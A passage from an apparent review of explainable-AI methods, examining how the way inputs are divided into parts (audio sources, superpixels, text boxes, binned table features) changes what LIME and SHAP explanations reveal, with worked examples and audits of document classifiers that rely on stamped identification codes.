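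A longer article on the same method, *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020), reports that audioLIME could explain the odd behaviour of a model that the researchers had deliberately confused. It also notes a basic limit of the method, which is that an explanation can show that the vocals were important but not whether the model responded to their pitch, rhythm or timbre. The experiments used snippets of two or three seconds and didn't divide them in time, so they also couldn't show which moment mattered.

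### How separation errors enter the scores

Errors in separation change what the parts contain. Suppose a recording contains vocals and drums, and the program wrongly puts 20% of the drum sound into the "vocals". Model A outputs the share of the drum sound that is in its input, and model B outputs 1 if that share is at least 90%. Neither model uses the vocals.

| Parts in the mix | Share of drums heard | Model A | Model B |
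|---|---|---|---|
| "Vocals" and "drums" | 100% | 1.0 | 1 |
| "Drums" only | 80% | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Vocals" only | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With perfect separation, the drums would score 1 and the vocals 0 for both models. With the error, and equal weights for the four mixes, the vocals score 0.2 for model A and 0.5 for model B, the same as the drums. A fairly small leak can produce a large error in the explanation if the model has a threshold. R² is 1 for model A, so local fidelity doesn't reveal the error, and more samples don't correct the scores for either model.

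Separation can also lose some of the sound, so that the sources don't add up to the original recording. The all-ones vector then no longer returns the original, and LIME explains the prediction for a slightly different piece of music. An analyst can prevent this by subtracting the sources from the recording and treating the remainder as one more part. The separated sources may also contain artefacts, which a classifier may respond to as it does to a grey patch in a photograph. If the separation program has no category for an instrument, that instrument's sound ends up in another part or in a catch-all part whose score can't be broken down by instrument.

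Users can detect some of these errors by listening. A user who plays the "vocals" alone and hears drums knows to distrust the score. There is no such simple test for content leaking between two superpixels. A more formal check is to repeat the explanation with a different separation program and see whether the ranking stays the same.

Later work has moved away from a fixed list of sources. *LMAC-TD* (2024) also uses a source-separation network, but feeds it the classifier's internal representations and has it produce an audible explanation directly. This explanation can be a sound that doesn't match any one instrument. But the method needs access to the classifier's internals, and a listener can't easily tell whether a flaw in the sound comes from the classifier or from the network that generated it.

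## Comparisons with parts chosen by people

The malaria test compared superpixels with areas that people had marked. People can also draw the parts themselves, or read a finished explanation and try to predict what the model will do.

### Superpixels drawn by the user

*LIMEcraft*, by Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, describes a version of LIME in which the user outlines an area of the image or uploads a mask. K-means, an algorithm that groups similar pixels, then divides the selected area and the rest of the image separately, so no superpixel crosses the boundary. The user chooses the number of superpixels inside and outside the area, and the program suggests numbers that keep them about equal in size. In one photograph of a skin lesion, ordinary LIME divided the lesion into only two parts and the surrounding skin into much smaller ones. With LIMEcraft, the user can divide the lesion into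 more superpixels.

The user can also change the colour, size, position or rotation of the outlined area and see how the prediction changes. These edits test properties that a presence vector cannot express. The researchers tried them on a network that sorts lesions into seven classes with 64.6% accuracy. It gave one lesion a 55% probability of being a "melanocytic nevus", a common mole. Changing the lesion's colour made the network predict a benign keratosis with 99.8% probability. Enlarging the lesion made melanoma the top class, at 53%. Removing hair from the picture lowered the probability of a mole to 34% and put melanoma first. The researchers write that removing the hair did not drastically change the prediction, so the conclusion still depends on what the user regards as a large change.

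Hryniewska and colleagues tested robustness by adding noise of increasing strength to ten pictures of handwritten digits and measuring how much the explanations changed. Explanations based on a hand-drawn outline of the digit changed less than LIME's under strong noise, but the two methods gave similar results with little or no noise. Both used K-means, so the difference came from the outline. Part of the gain was automatic, however, because the outline stayed fixed while LIME had to segment each noisy picture again. LIME might have been more stable if it had reused the superpixels from the clean picture.

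Twenty people then used both methods to examine an Inception v3 network on five everyday pictures. They rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, with the largest differences for the superpixel boundaries and the ability to change the number of superpixels. Their answers differed on whether editing the pictures made weaknesses easier to detect and whether they would use the tool again. The survey recorded only their opinions, not whether anyone had found a real flaw in the network.

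### Expert knowledge as a benchmark

Drawing parts by hand takes too long for thousands of pictures. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues wanted to know whether programs can find the parts that experts would choose, and Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, proposed a score for this. A program proposes groups of low-level features, such as pixels or words. Each group $g$ gets an alignment $a(g)$ between 0 and 1, and the score for an input with $d$ features is

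$$\text{FIXScore} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{g \in G_i} a(g),$$

where $G_i$ contains the groups that include feature $i$. A feature that belongs to no group counts as 0.

If experts have outlined the right groups, $a(g)$ is the Jaccard overlap between $g$ and the outline it matches best. Suppose the first four pixels of a ten-pixel picture show the gallbladder and the other six show the liver. Two groups of five pixels have overlaps of 0.80 and 0.83, for a score of 0.82. A single group with all ten pixels scores 0.60, its overlap with the liver. Ten groups of one pixel each score only 0.20, although none of them mixes the two organs. This version of the score therefore strongly favours large groups.

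The benchmark has six datasets. For gallbladder operations, surgeons outlined the organs. For chest X-rays, another neural network outlined the anatomical structures, because the researchers found no dataset with both diagnoses and outlines. The other four datasets have no outlines, so a formula based on expert knowledge calculates the alignment. In maps of matter in the universe, for example, a good group consists mostly of empty regions or mostly of dense clusters. The remaining three cover changes in the brightness of astronomical objects, politeness in discussions between Wikipedia editors, and emotions in Reddit comments.

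| Groups | Surgery | Chest X-rays | Maps of matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture as one group | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Random groups | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Square patches | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Quickshift | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Watershed | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| SAM | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. But on the surgery images, treating the whole picture as one group scores higher than every segmentation algorithm, although it is useless as a division into parts. Its score equals the share of the picture that the largest outlined structure covers, so 0.46 means only that this structure fills nearly half of an average picture. On the maps of matter, random groups do as well as SAM. Only the X-ray results could help an analyst choose an algorithm, and the reference parts there are another network's output.

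For politeness, the formula is biased towards the smallest groups instead. A group's alignment is the average similarity between its words and whichever category of polite expressions fits the group best. Suppose "sorry" has a similarity of 0.9 to apologies and 0.3 to gratitude, while "thanks" has the reverse. They score 0.9 each as separate groups, but only 0.6 as one group, because both have to match the same category. Jin and colleagues report that single words align best with expert knowledge (0.69, compared with 0.64 for phrases and 0.61 for sentences), but under their formula, splitting a phrase or sentence into words can never lower the score.

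A bigger limitation is that the score depends only on the input and the groups. The score would stay the same if someone replaced the model with one that ignored the picture. The benchmark can therefore show whether experts would recognise the parts, but not whether an explanation with those parts describes a model accurately.

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extends the benchmark to explanations that language models write about their own answers. An evaluating model splits each explanation into single claims, discards those with no basis in the input, and compares the rest with expert-approved criteria. Each claim gets 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none, and the average is the score. Across six models and four prompting methods, average scores ranged from about 0.66 to 0.92 for recognising emotions but only from 0.30 to 0.56 for predicting sepsis. Havaldar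 and colleagues found no consistent link between these scores and the accuracy of the answers, so a model can be right while giving reasons that experts wouldn't accept. The score doesn't show whether the stated reasons produced the answer, a limitation it shares with the original benchmark.

### Do the parts help readers predict the model?

People can recognise a part without learning anything about the model from it. In the user study for *ConEx* (2026), a method that explains image classifiers with recurring visual concepts, participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and picked the best match from five candidates. They also described each concept they recognised in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. The study tested whether people understand the parts in the same way, but didn't ask them to predict anything about the classifier.

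*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) comes closer. Participants read explanations based on concepts a program had found in the texts, inferred the model's output, and rated their confidence. The researchers used beer reviews and news topics, the two tasks people had found hardest without explanations.

| Concepts from | Correct, beer reviews | Correct, news topics | Confidence, beer | Confidence, news |
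|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept, the new method | 98% | 87% | 4.45 | 4.55 |
| Concept-Shap | 83% | 78% | 4.22 | 3.80 |

Easier concepts were associated with better predictions, which supports choosing parts that suit the audience. But the study compares complete methods, so the gain may not come from the concepts alone. A concept can also reveal the model's prediction. A reader who sees that "football" mattered will guess that the model predicted "sport", even without knowing how it would classify an article about a stadium's finances.

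Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, avoided that shortcut by testing predictions for a new question. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions, they used a perturbation method to explain a model's answer to one question about a passage, then asked another language model, GPT-5-mini, to predict its answer to a different question about the same passage. Because the predictor was a language model, the results are only indirect evidence about people. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

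| Explanation given to the predictor | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Sentence and its highest-scoring word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Highest-scoring evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Sentences improved the predictions, but single words didn't. Hong and Roth attribute the difference to a single word's lack of context. That can't be the whole reason, because predictions were worse with the sentence and word together than with the sentence alone, and rewriting the evidence removed most of the benefit. The predictor seems to have been sensitive to the form of the explanation as well as the size of its parts.

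Better predictions are hard to interpret. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from information about the passage and the question that would help predict any competent model's answers. Sentences may help for the same reason, since a good sentence can point to the correct answer whether or not the model used it.

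### Human concepts or the model's evidence

Many of these studies assume that the best parts are the ones people already use. Sokol and Flach argue that an interpretable representation is meant to encode concepts that mean something to its audience, and that parts created by users usually work better than automatic ones, though they are impractical at scale. Jin and colleagues argue that attributions are only as interpretable as the features they score. Surgeons discuss safety in terms of organs, so they can compare a score for the gallbladder with what they know, but they can't do much with a score for an irregular patch of pink tissue. Choosing human concepts also doesn't make the scores false. If removing the gallbladder from the input lowers the output by 0.3, the score accurately describes the model's behavior and may be what the surgeon needs to know.

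The opposing argument is that an explanation must describe the model before it can help anyone. Sun (2026) writes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match the model's decision process, which gives users unjustified confidence and hides failures. Knab and colleagues, whose version of LIME uses object masks, also concede that an explanation users find intuitive may not reflect the model's logic.

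Jin and colleagues note that "puppy" may appear often in joyful comments, but they don't want it as a feature because it isn't tied to any emotion. If a classifier relies on "puppy", however, its developers need to know. A method that grouped words only by their emotional meaning might combine "puppy" with other words and hide this reliance.

Suppose a skin classifier outputs 0.8 when a ruler is visible in the photograph and 0.2 when it isn't, regardless of the lesion. A dermatologist outlines the lesion a little loosely and includes the ruler. If the outlined area and the remaining skin are the two parts, LIME gives the outlined area a weight of 0.6 and the skin 0, with an R² of 1. This result seems to confirm that the classifier relies on the lesion. If the ruler were a separate part, it would get the 0.6 and the lesion would get 0.

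*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking whether LIME's regions overlap with those that experts define, along with testing stability and fidelity. If the overlap is low, either the explanation is wrong or the model relies on something the experts consider irrelevant. An analyst who always assumes the explanation is wrong will discard accurate explanations that reveal a faulty model.

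### Finding what one expected

The LIMEcraft paper acknowledges that users won't mark something they don't expect to matter, such as a lesion they haven't noticed. The tool also scores the area outside the user's outline, so the explanation still covers an unmarked lesion. But the lesion may share a superpixel with healthy skin, and the reader then has little reason to suspect that the lesion matters.

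Expectations also affect how people judge explanations. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) calls this "explanation confirmation bias". Participants in that study rated highlights made by people above those made by integrated gradients, but only when the AI's answer was correct. The researchers noticed the bias in themselves too. They had thought a machine's highlights were good when they matched the words they would have chosen, and were disappointed otherwise.

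A user who can redraw the parts has more opportunities to be misled. Suppose noise and small changes in the boundary give an irrelevant area a 20% chance of ranking first in any one explanation. Over five independent attempts, the chance that it ranks first at least once is 67%. The user can reduce this risk by drawing the parts before seeing any scores and reporting every attempt. Having a second person draw the parts without knowing what the first expects would also help.

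### What could settle the dispute

The two positions conflict only when the model's evidence does not align with human concepts. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* reports that, for scanned documents, parts that followed the lines of text helped reveal that a classifier relied on identification codes, which superpixels often obscured. In this case, the parts that made sense to people also explained the model better.

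Preference ratings and expert alignment don't depend on what the model uses, so they can't show whether an explanation is right when the model relies on something people wouldn't expect. Asking people to predict the model's output can, but only if the test includes inputs where the model departs from the sensible answer. If a model gives the sensible answer for 90 of 100 pictures, a person who ignores the explanation and always predicts the sensible answer will be right 90 times. An explanation that exposes the flaw can add at most ten correct predictions, and it may add none if the test includes only ordinary pictures.

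A decisive experiment would train a model with a known flaw, keep the explainer and the fill the same, and vary only the parts. People would then predict the model's output on inputs where the flaw matters. None of the studies above did all of this. The result would probably depend on the flaw, since people can easily name and outline a ruler or a patch of snow, but not a faint texture spread across the whole picture.

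## Audits in which the choice of parts hid what a model used

Classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP, a public collection of scanned documents, have a known flaw that makes them similar to the experiment just described. The collection contains 400,000 pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and forms. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and the parties stamped identification codes on them to keep track of the documents. The codes are unrelated to the content of the pages, but a classifier can use them to guess the category. An auditor who explains such a classifier with LIME should see the code among the highest-scoring parts, though whether that happens depends on how LIME divides the page.

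### A shortcut printed on the page

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found codes on 92% of the 11,200 pages they annotated. They trained an XGBoost model only on features of these codes, such as their position, size and characters. It chose the right category for 69% of the test pages, while guessing would get about 6%. On handwritten pages, about 99.9% of the codes begin with a 5. One possible reason is that documents of the same kind were filed together and received neighbouring numbers, but Larson and Leach couldn't confirm this.

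They painted the codes white on the test pages to find out how much trained networks use them. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 90.9% to 87.7%. As a control, they ran the same test on six models that had never been trained on RVL-CDIP, and five became slightly more accurate without the codes. Erasing the codes therefore didn't make the pages harder to classify in general, so the ResNet-50's drop in accuracy must come from what it had learned about the codes.

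The image networks lost between 11.6 and 18.3 points on the 3,553 test pages whose content didn't clearly fit one category, but only between 2.2 and 3.6 points on the other pages. An auditor who explains predictions only for typical pages will probably see less of the shortcut than one who also includes ambiguous ones.

### Nine ways to divide a page

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three categories it often confused. They varied how LIME divided the page but always filled the removed parts with black.

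Besides Quickshift and SLIC, they tried text boxes from a text-recognition program, a 4×4 grid, and mixtures that keep the text boxes and divide the rest of the page into a grid. In the table, consistency is the average Spearman correlation between rankings from repeated runs, each with new random samples.

| Parts | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
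| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one part | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
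| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone have the best insertion and deletion scores, and Telnoff and colleagues conclude that parts should follow the structure of a document. The consistency scores are weaker support for this than they seem, because they partly reflect the number of parts. The most consistent division is the 4×4 grid, which cuts through lines of text but has only 16 parts, so LIME can estimate their scores well from few samples. When the researchers divided the space around the text boxes more finely, consistency fell from 0.843 to 0.615, below SLIC's. A coarse grid can also give consistent scores while hiding a code, because the code always shares its score with everything else in its cell.

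R² doesn't clearly favour document-based parts either. Quickshift's 0.389 is higher than the R² of all four mixtures with a 4×4 or finer grid.

Insertion and deletion scores are more informative together. If an explanation ranked the parts at random and both tests used the same fill, the two scores would be equal on average, because both tests would show the classifier random selections of parts. The gap between the scores therefore measures how much better the ranking is than a random one. It is 0.73 for text boxes, 0.46 for the plain grid, 0.29 for SLIC and 0.01 for Quickshift. Quickshift's deletion score is low probably because the output drops sharply whichever superpixels turn black first, rather than because the ranking is good. When the rest of the page is a single part, the gap is −0.18, which is worse than random, although this division has the highest R² in the table.

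The article's text gives the plain grid a deletion score of 0.389, but its table gives 0.126. The text explains the bad score by saying that coarse cells may combine useful content with uninformative background. If the table is right, the score isn't bad and this explanation is unnecessary. The number 0.389 appears twice in the table, as Quickshift's R² and as an insertion score, so its use in the text may be a copying error. The text also swaps the deletion scores of Quickshift and SLIC, but they are so close that the swap hardly matters.

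### Where the codes ranked

Telnoff and colleagues checked by hand how LIME ranked the code on 60 pages. With text boxes as the parts, the code ranked first on 15 pages. With SLIC superpixels, it ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so someone who looked only at the top five superpixels, which is what lime displays by default, would have missed it.

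An average rank of 39 is about what chance would produce. A rank of 71 requires a page with at least 71 superpixels, and if a page had 77, a random order would rank the code 39th on average. SLIC's ranking therefore seems to have contained almost no information about the code on these pages.

Telnoff and colleagues blame the size of the superpixels, arguing that the small code shares one with the surrounding paper, which dilutes the code's importance. But a part's score measures the effect of removing the whole part, so blank paper can't dilute it unless removing the paper also changes the output. Removing blank paper wouldn't change the output with a white fill, but the black fill used here turns each removed piece into a black patch, and the classifier may respond to such patches more strongly than to a missing code. Text boxes avoid most of this problem because LIME never blacks out the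 paper between them.

The comparison therefore changes both the parts and the area that LIME can turn black. Running SLIC again with a white fill would help to separate their effects. Some codes may also have ranked low because a superpixel boundary ran through them. If the classifier needs the whole code, each half gets only part of the code's score, as with the shape that spanned two superpixels.

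The selection of pages also favours text boxes, because the researchers checked SLIC's ranking only on the 15 pages where text boxes had ranked the code first. They don't report how often SLIC ranked the code first when text boxes didn't. The result is good evidence that the choice of parts can hide a code, but it doesn't show how much more often text boxes find one than SLIC does.

The code's first rank on 15 of 60 pages and Larson and Leach's loss of 3.2 points of accuracy both indicate that such networks use the codes, but neither gives the share of predictions that would change without them. Removing the code can lower the probability of a category without changing which category the network predicts, and a prediction that changes from one wrong category to another doesn't affect accuracy.

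### Explainers that missed the codes

An earlier audit, *The Reality of High Performing Deep Learning Models* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2024), ran nine explainers on ten document classifiers. Most did poorly, and only two gave relatively faithful explanations: Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses a network's internals. According to Telnoff and colleagues, standard LIME failed to reveal the codes in this audit because the areas it removed were too coarse.

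Saifullah and colleagues also searched for edits to a page that would change the prediction. On RVL-CDIP, they found that between 25% and 50% of predictions depended strongly on seemingly irrelevant features, and up to 60% did in some categories. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the 25–50% to the codes, but Saifullah and colleagues' figure covers all such features, so the codes' share may be smaller.

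*DocXplain* (2024), by the same researchers, describes an explainer for documents. The explainer separates the printed marks from the blank background and groups the marks in three ways, roughly into words, lines and blocks of text. It then removes one part at a time, turning text white or background black, and records how far the output falls.

The program divides each score by the area of its part, much as Papadeas and colleagues divided a score by the length of its segment. Dividing by area helps small marks such as codes stand out, but it also magnifies small, meaningless changes in the output when a part is tiny.

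The researchers compared DocXplain with nine other methods and report that it did as well or better. LIME and KernelSHAP used SLIC superpixels in this comparison. The main faithfulness test may favour DocXplain because the test removed small patches by swapping black and white, which is close to how DocXplain removes parts. The methods also differ in more than their choice of parts, since LIME removes many parts at once.

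For an audit, DocXplain's three groupings are more useful separately than in the combined map, which adds up their scores. If a code scores highly as a word but its whole line doesn't, the sum can hide the difference. DocXplain also merges very small marks into the background to reduce noise, so an auditor should check that the code is still a separate part.

### Routine choices in a table

Someone has to decide how to represent each feature in a table, and that decision can change the parts before the explainer runs. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested such decisions in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using two sets of US survey data from Virginia in 2018. The task in ACS Income is to predict whether each of 46,144 people earns more than 50,000 dollars, and in ACS Public Coverage whether each of 25,524 people has public health insurance. They used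 SHAP to explain the predictions of XGBoost models.

The first experiment binned age and retrained the model on the binned data. On ACS Income, age moved by as many as 20 places in the SHAP ranking for some people. When age had been the most important feature, it frequently fell by three to five places. On average, age became more important as the number of bins grew. The effect varied by age group, and in one comparison the people in the third bin had the most changes in rank.

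A move of 20 places may reflect only a small change in the score for age. ACS Income has only eight features, but the ranking is much longer because the researchers gave each category of a feature such as occupation its own column, and many of those columns probably have scores close to zero. The falls from first place are more informative, because a reader who looks at only the top few features would notice them.

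The researchers also tried different groupings of race. Separating one group from all the others lowered the average score for race. When they compared "Asian" with everyone else, race ranked first for far fewer people, but its average score for those people was higher than before. An average over the whole dataset would therefore have hidden a stronger effect on a few people. On ACS Public Coverage, merging two of the categories reduced the importance of race to nearly zero.

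If the model is retrained on merged categories, a low score for race can be correct, because the new model can't use race to tell the merged groups apart. But it may still treat those groups differently through related features, and its explanation can't be used to judge the old model. Hwang and colleagues' second experiment kept the trained model and changed only how the explainer represented the inputs. Age again became less important in the explanations, as it did for some people in Patel's similar experiment. Hwang and colleagues warn that such ordinary choices could make a discriminatory model look neutral, intentionally or not.

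A small example shows how an auditor could notice the problem. Suppose a lender's model starts each applicant's score at 0.2, adds 0.2 for applicants aged 35 or over and 0.4 for those with a degree, and rejects anyone who scores below 0.5. The background data contain four people aged 30, 40, 40 and 50, two of whom have degrees. The applicant is 30 and has no degree. In the second row of the table, a program has replaced every age under 50 with 40 before the explanation.

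| Ages in the explanation | Average output | Score for age | Score for degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Binned | 0.60 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Binning ages makes age seem irrelevant, although the model scores this applicant 0.2 lower than it would score a 40-year-old. Both totals lead to a rejection, so an auditor who checks only whether the explanation matches the decision, as Hwang and colleagues' own measure of fidelity does, will see nothing wrong. Comparing the totals with the model's actual output of 0.20 reveals the difference.

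This check requires the original data. In the audit Hwang and colleagues consider, the auditor receives only processed data and can query the model but not look inside it. They recommend that audits also cover data engineering decisions. Even with the original data, the check won't flag a model that was itself trained on binned ages, because the explanation adds up to the model's real output.

### What an auditor can check

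If an auditor already suspects a cue, the simplest test is to change only that cue and compare the outputs. In a document, the auditor can paint the code white. Erasing an unimportant mark of similar size shows how much of the change in output comes from the erasure itself. In a table, the auditor can change the applicant's age in the original data. Neither test requires an explainer, but both work only for cues that someone has thought of.

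To search for other cues, the auditor should explain the same predictions with several representations, such as text boxes, superpixels and a grid, and look at the results separately. If a code ranks first in one explanation and 39th in another, averaging the two would hide the most useful finding. Erasing the code can settle which explanation to believe. Repeating at least one explanation with a different fill also helps.

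The parts must be small enough that the suspected cue fills much of one. Suppose a page measures 750 by 1,000 pixels and the code on it measures 150 by 20, or 0.4% of the page. In a 4×4 grid, the code fills at most 6% of a cell. With 75 equal superpixels, it fills at most 30% of one. The code can fill half of a part only if the page is divided into at least 125 equal parts, and a stable ranking of that many parts requires more samples. A better solution is to give the code its own part and divide the rest of the page with the 4×4 grid. This takes only 17 parts and gives the code its own score.

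An auditor can also test the representation before relying on it, by running LIME on pages where erasing the code clearly changes the prediction. If LIME doesn't rank the code highly on those pages, a low ranking for codes on other pages is no evidence that the classifier ignores them.

Finally, other people can judge an explanation only if they know how the auditor produced it. Patel observes that people rarely record the representation of a feature alongside the explanation. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a template for describing explainers, includes the type of parts in its entry on LIME. For a particular audit, a record should be more specific and include:

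- the program and version, with all settings, including defaults;
- a saved copy of the parts, with their number and sizes;
- the fill, the number of samples and the random seeds;
- any binning or merging of categories before the data reached the model or the explainer;
- the original input and the model's output for it;
- every representation the auditor tried, including those that showed nothing suspicious.

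The saved copy of the parts matters even when the settings are complete, because the same settings can divide two pages very differently. A second auditor can use the copy to see immediately whether the code had its own part.
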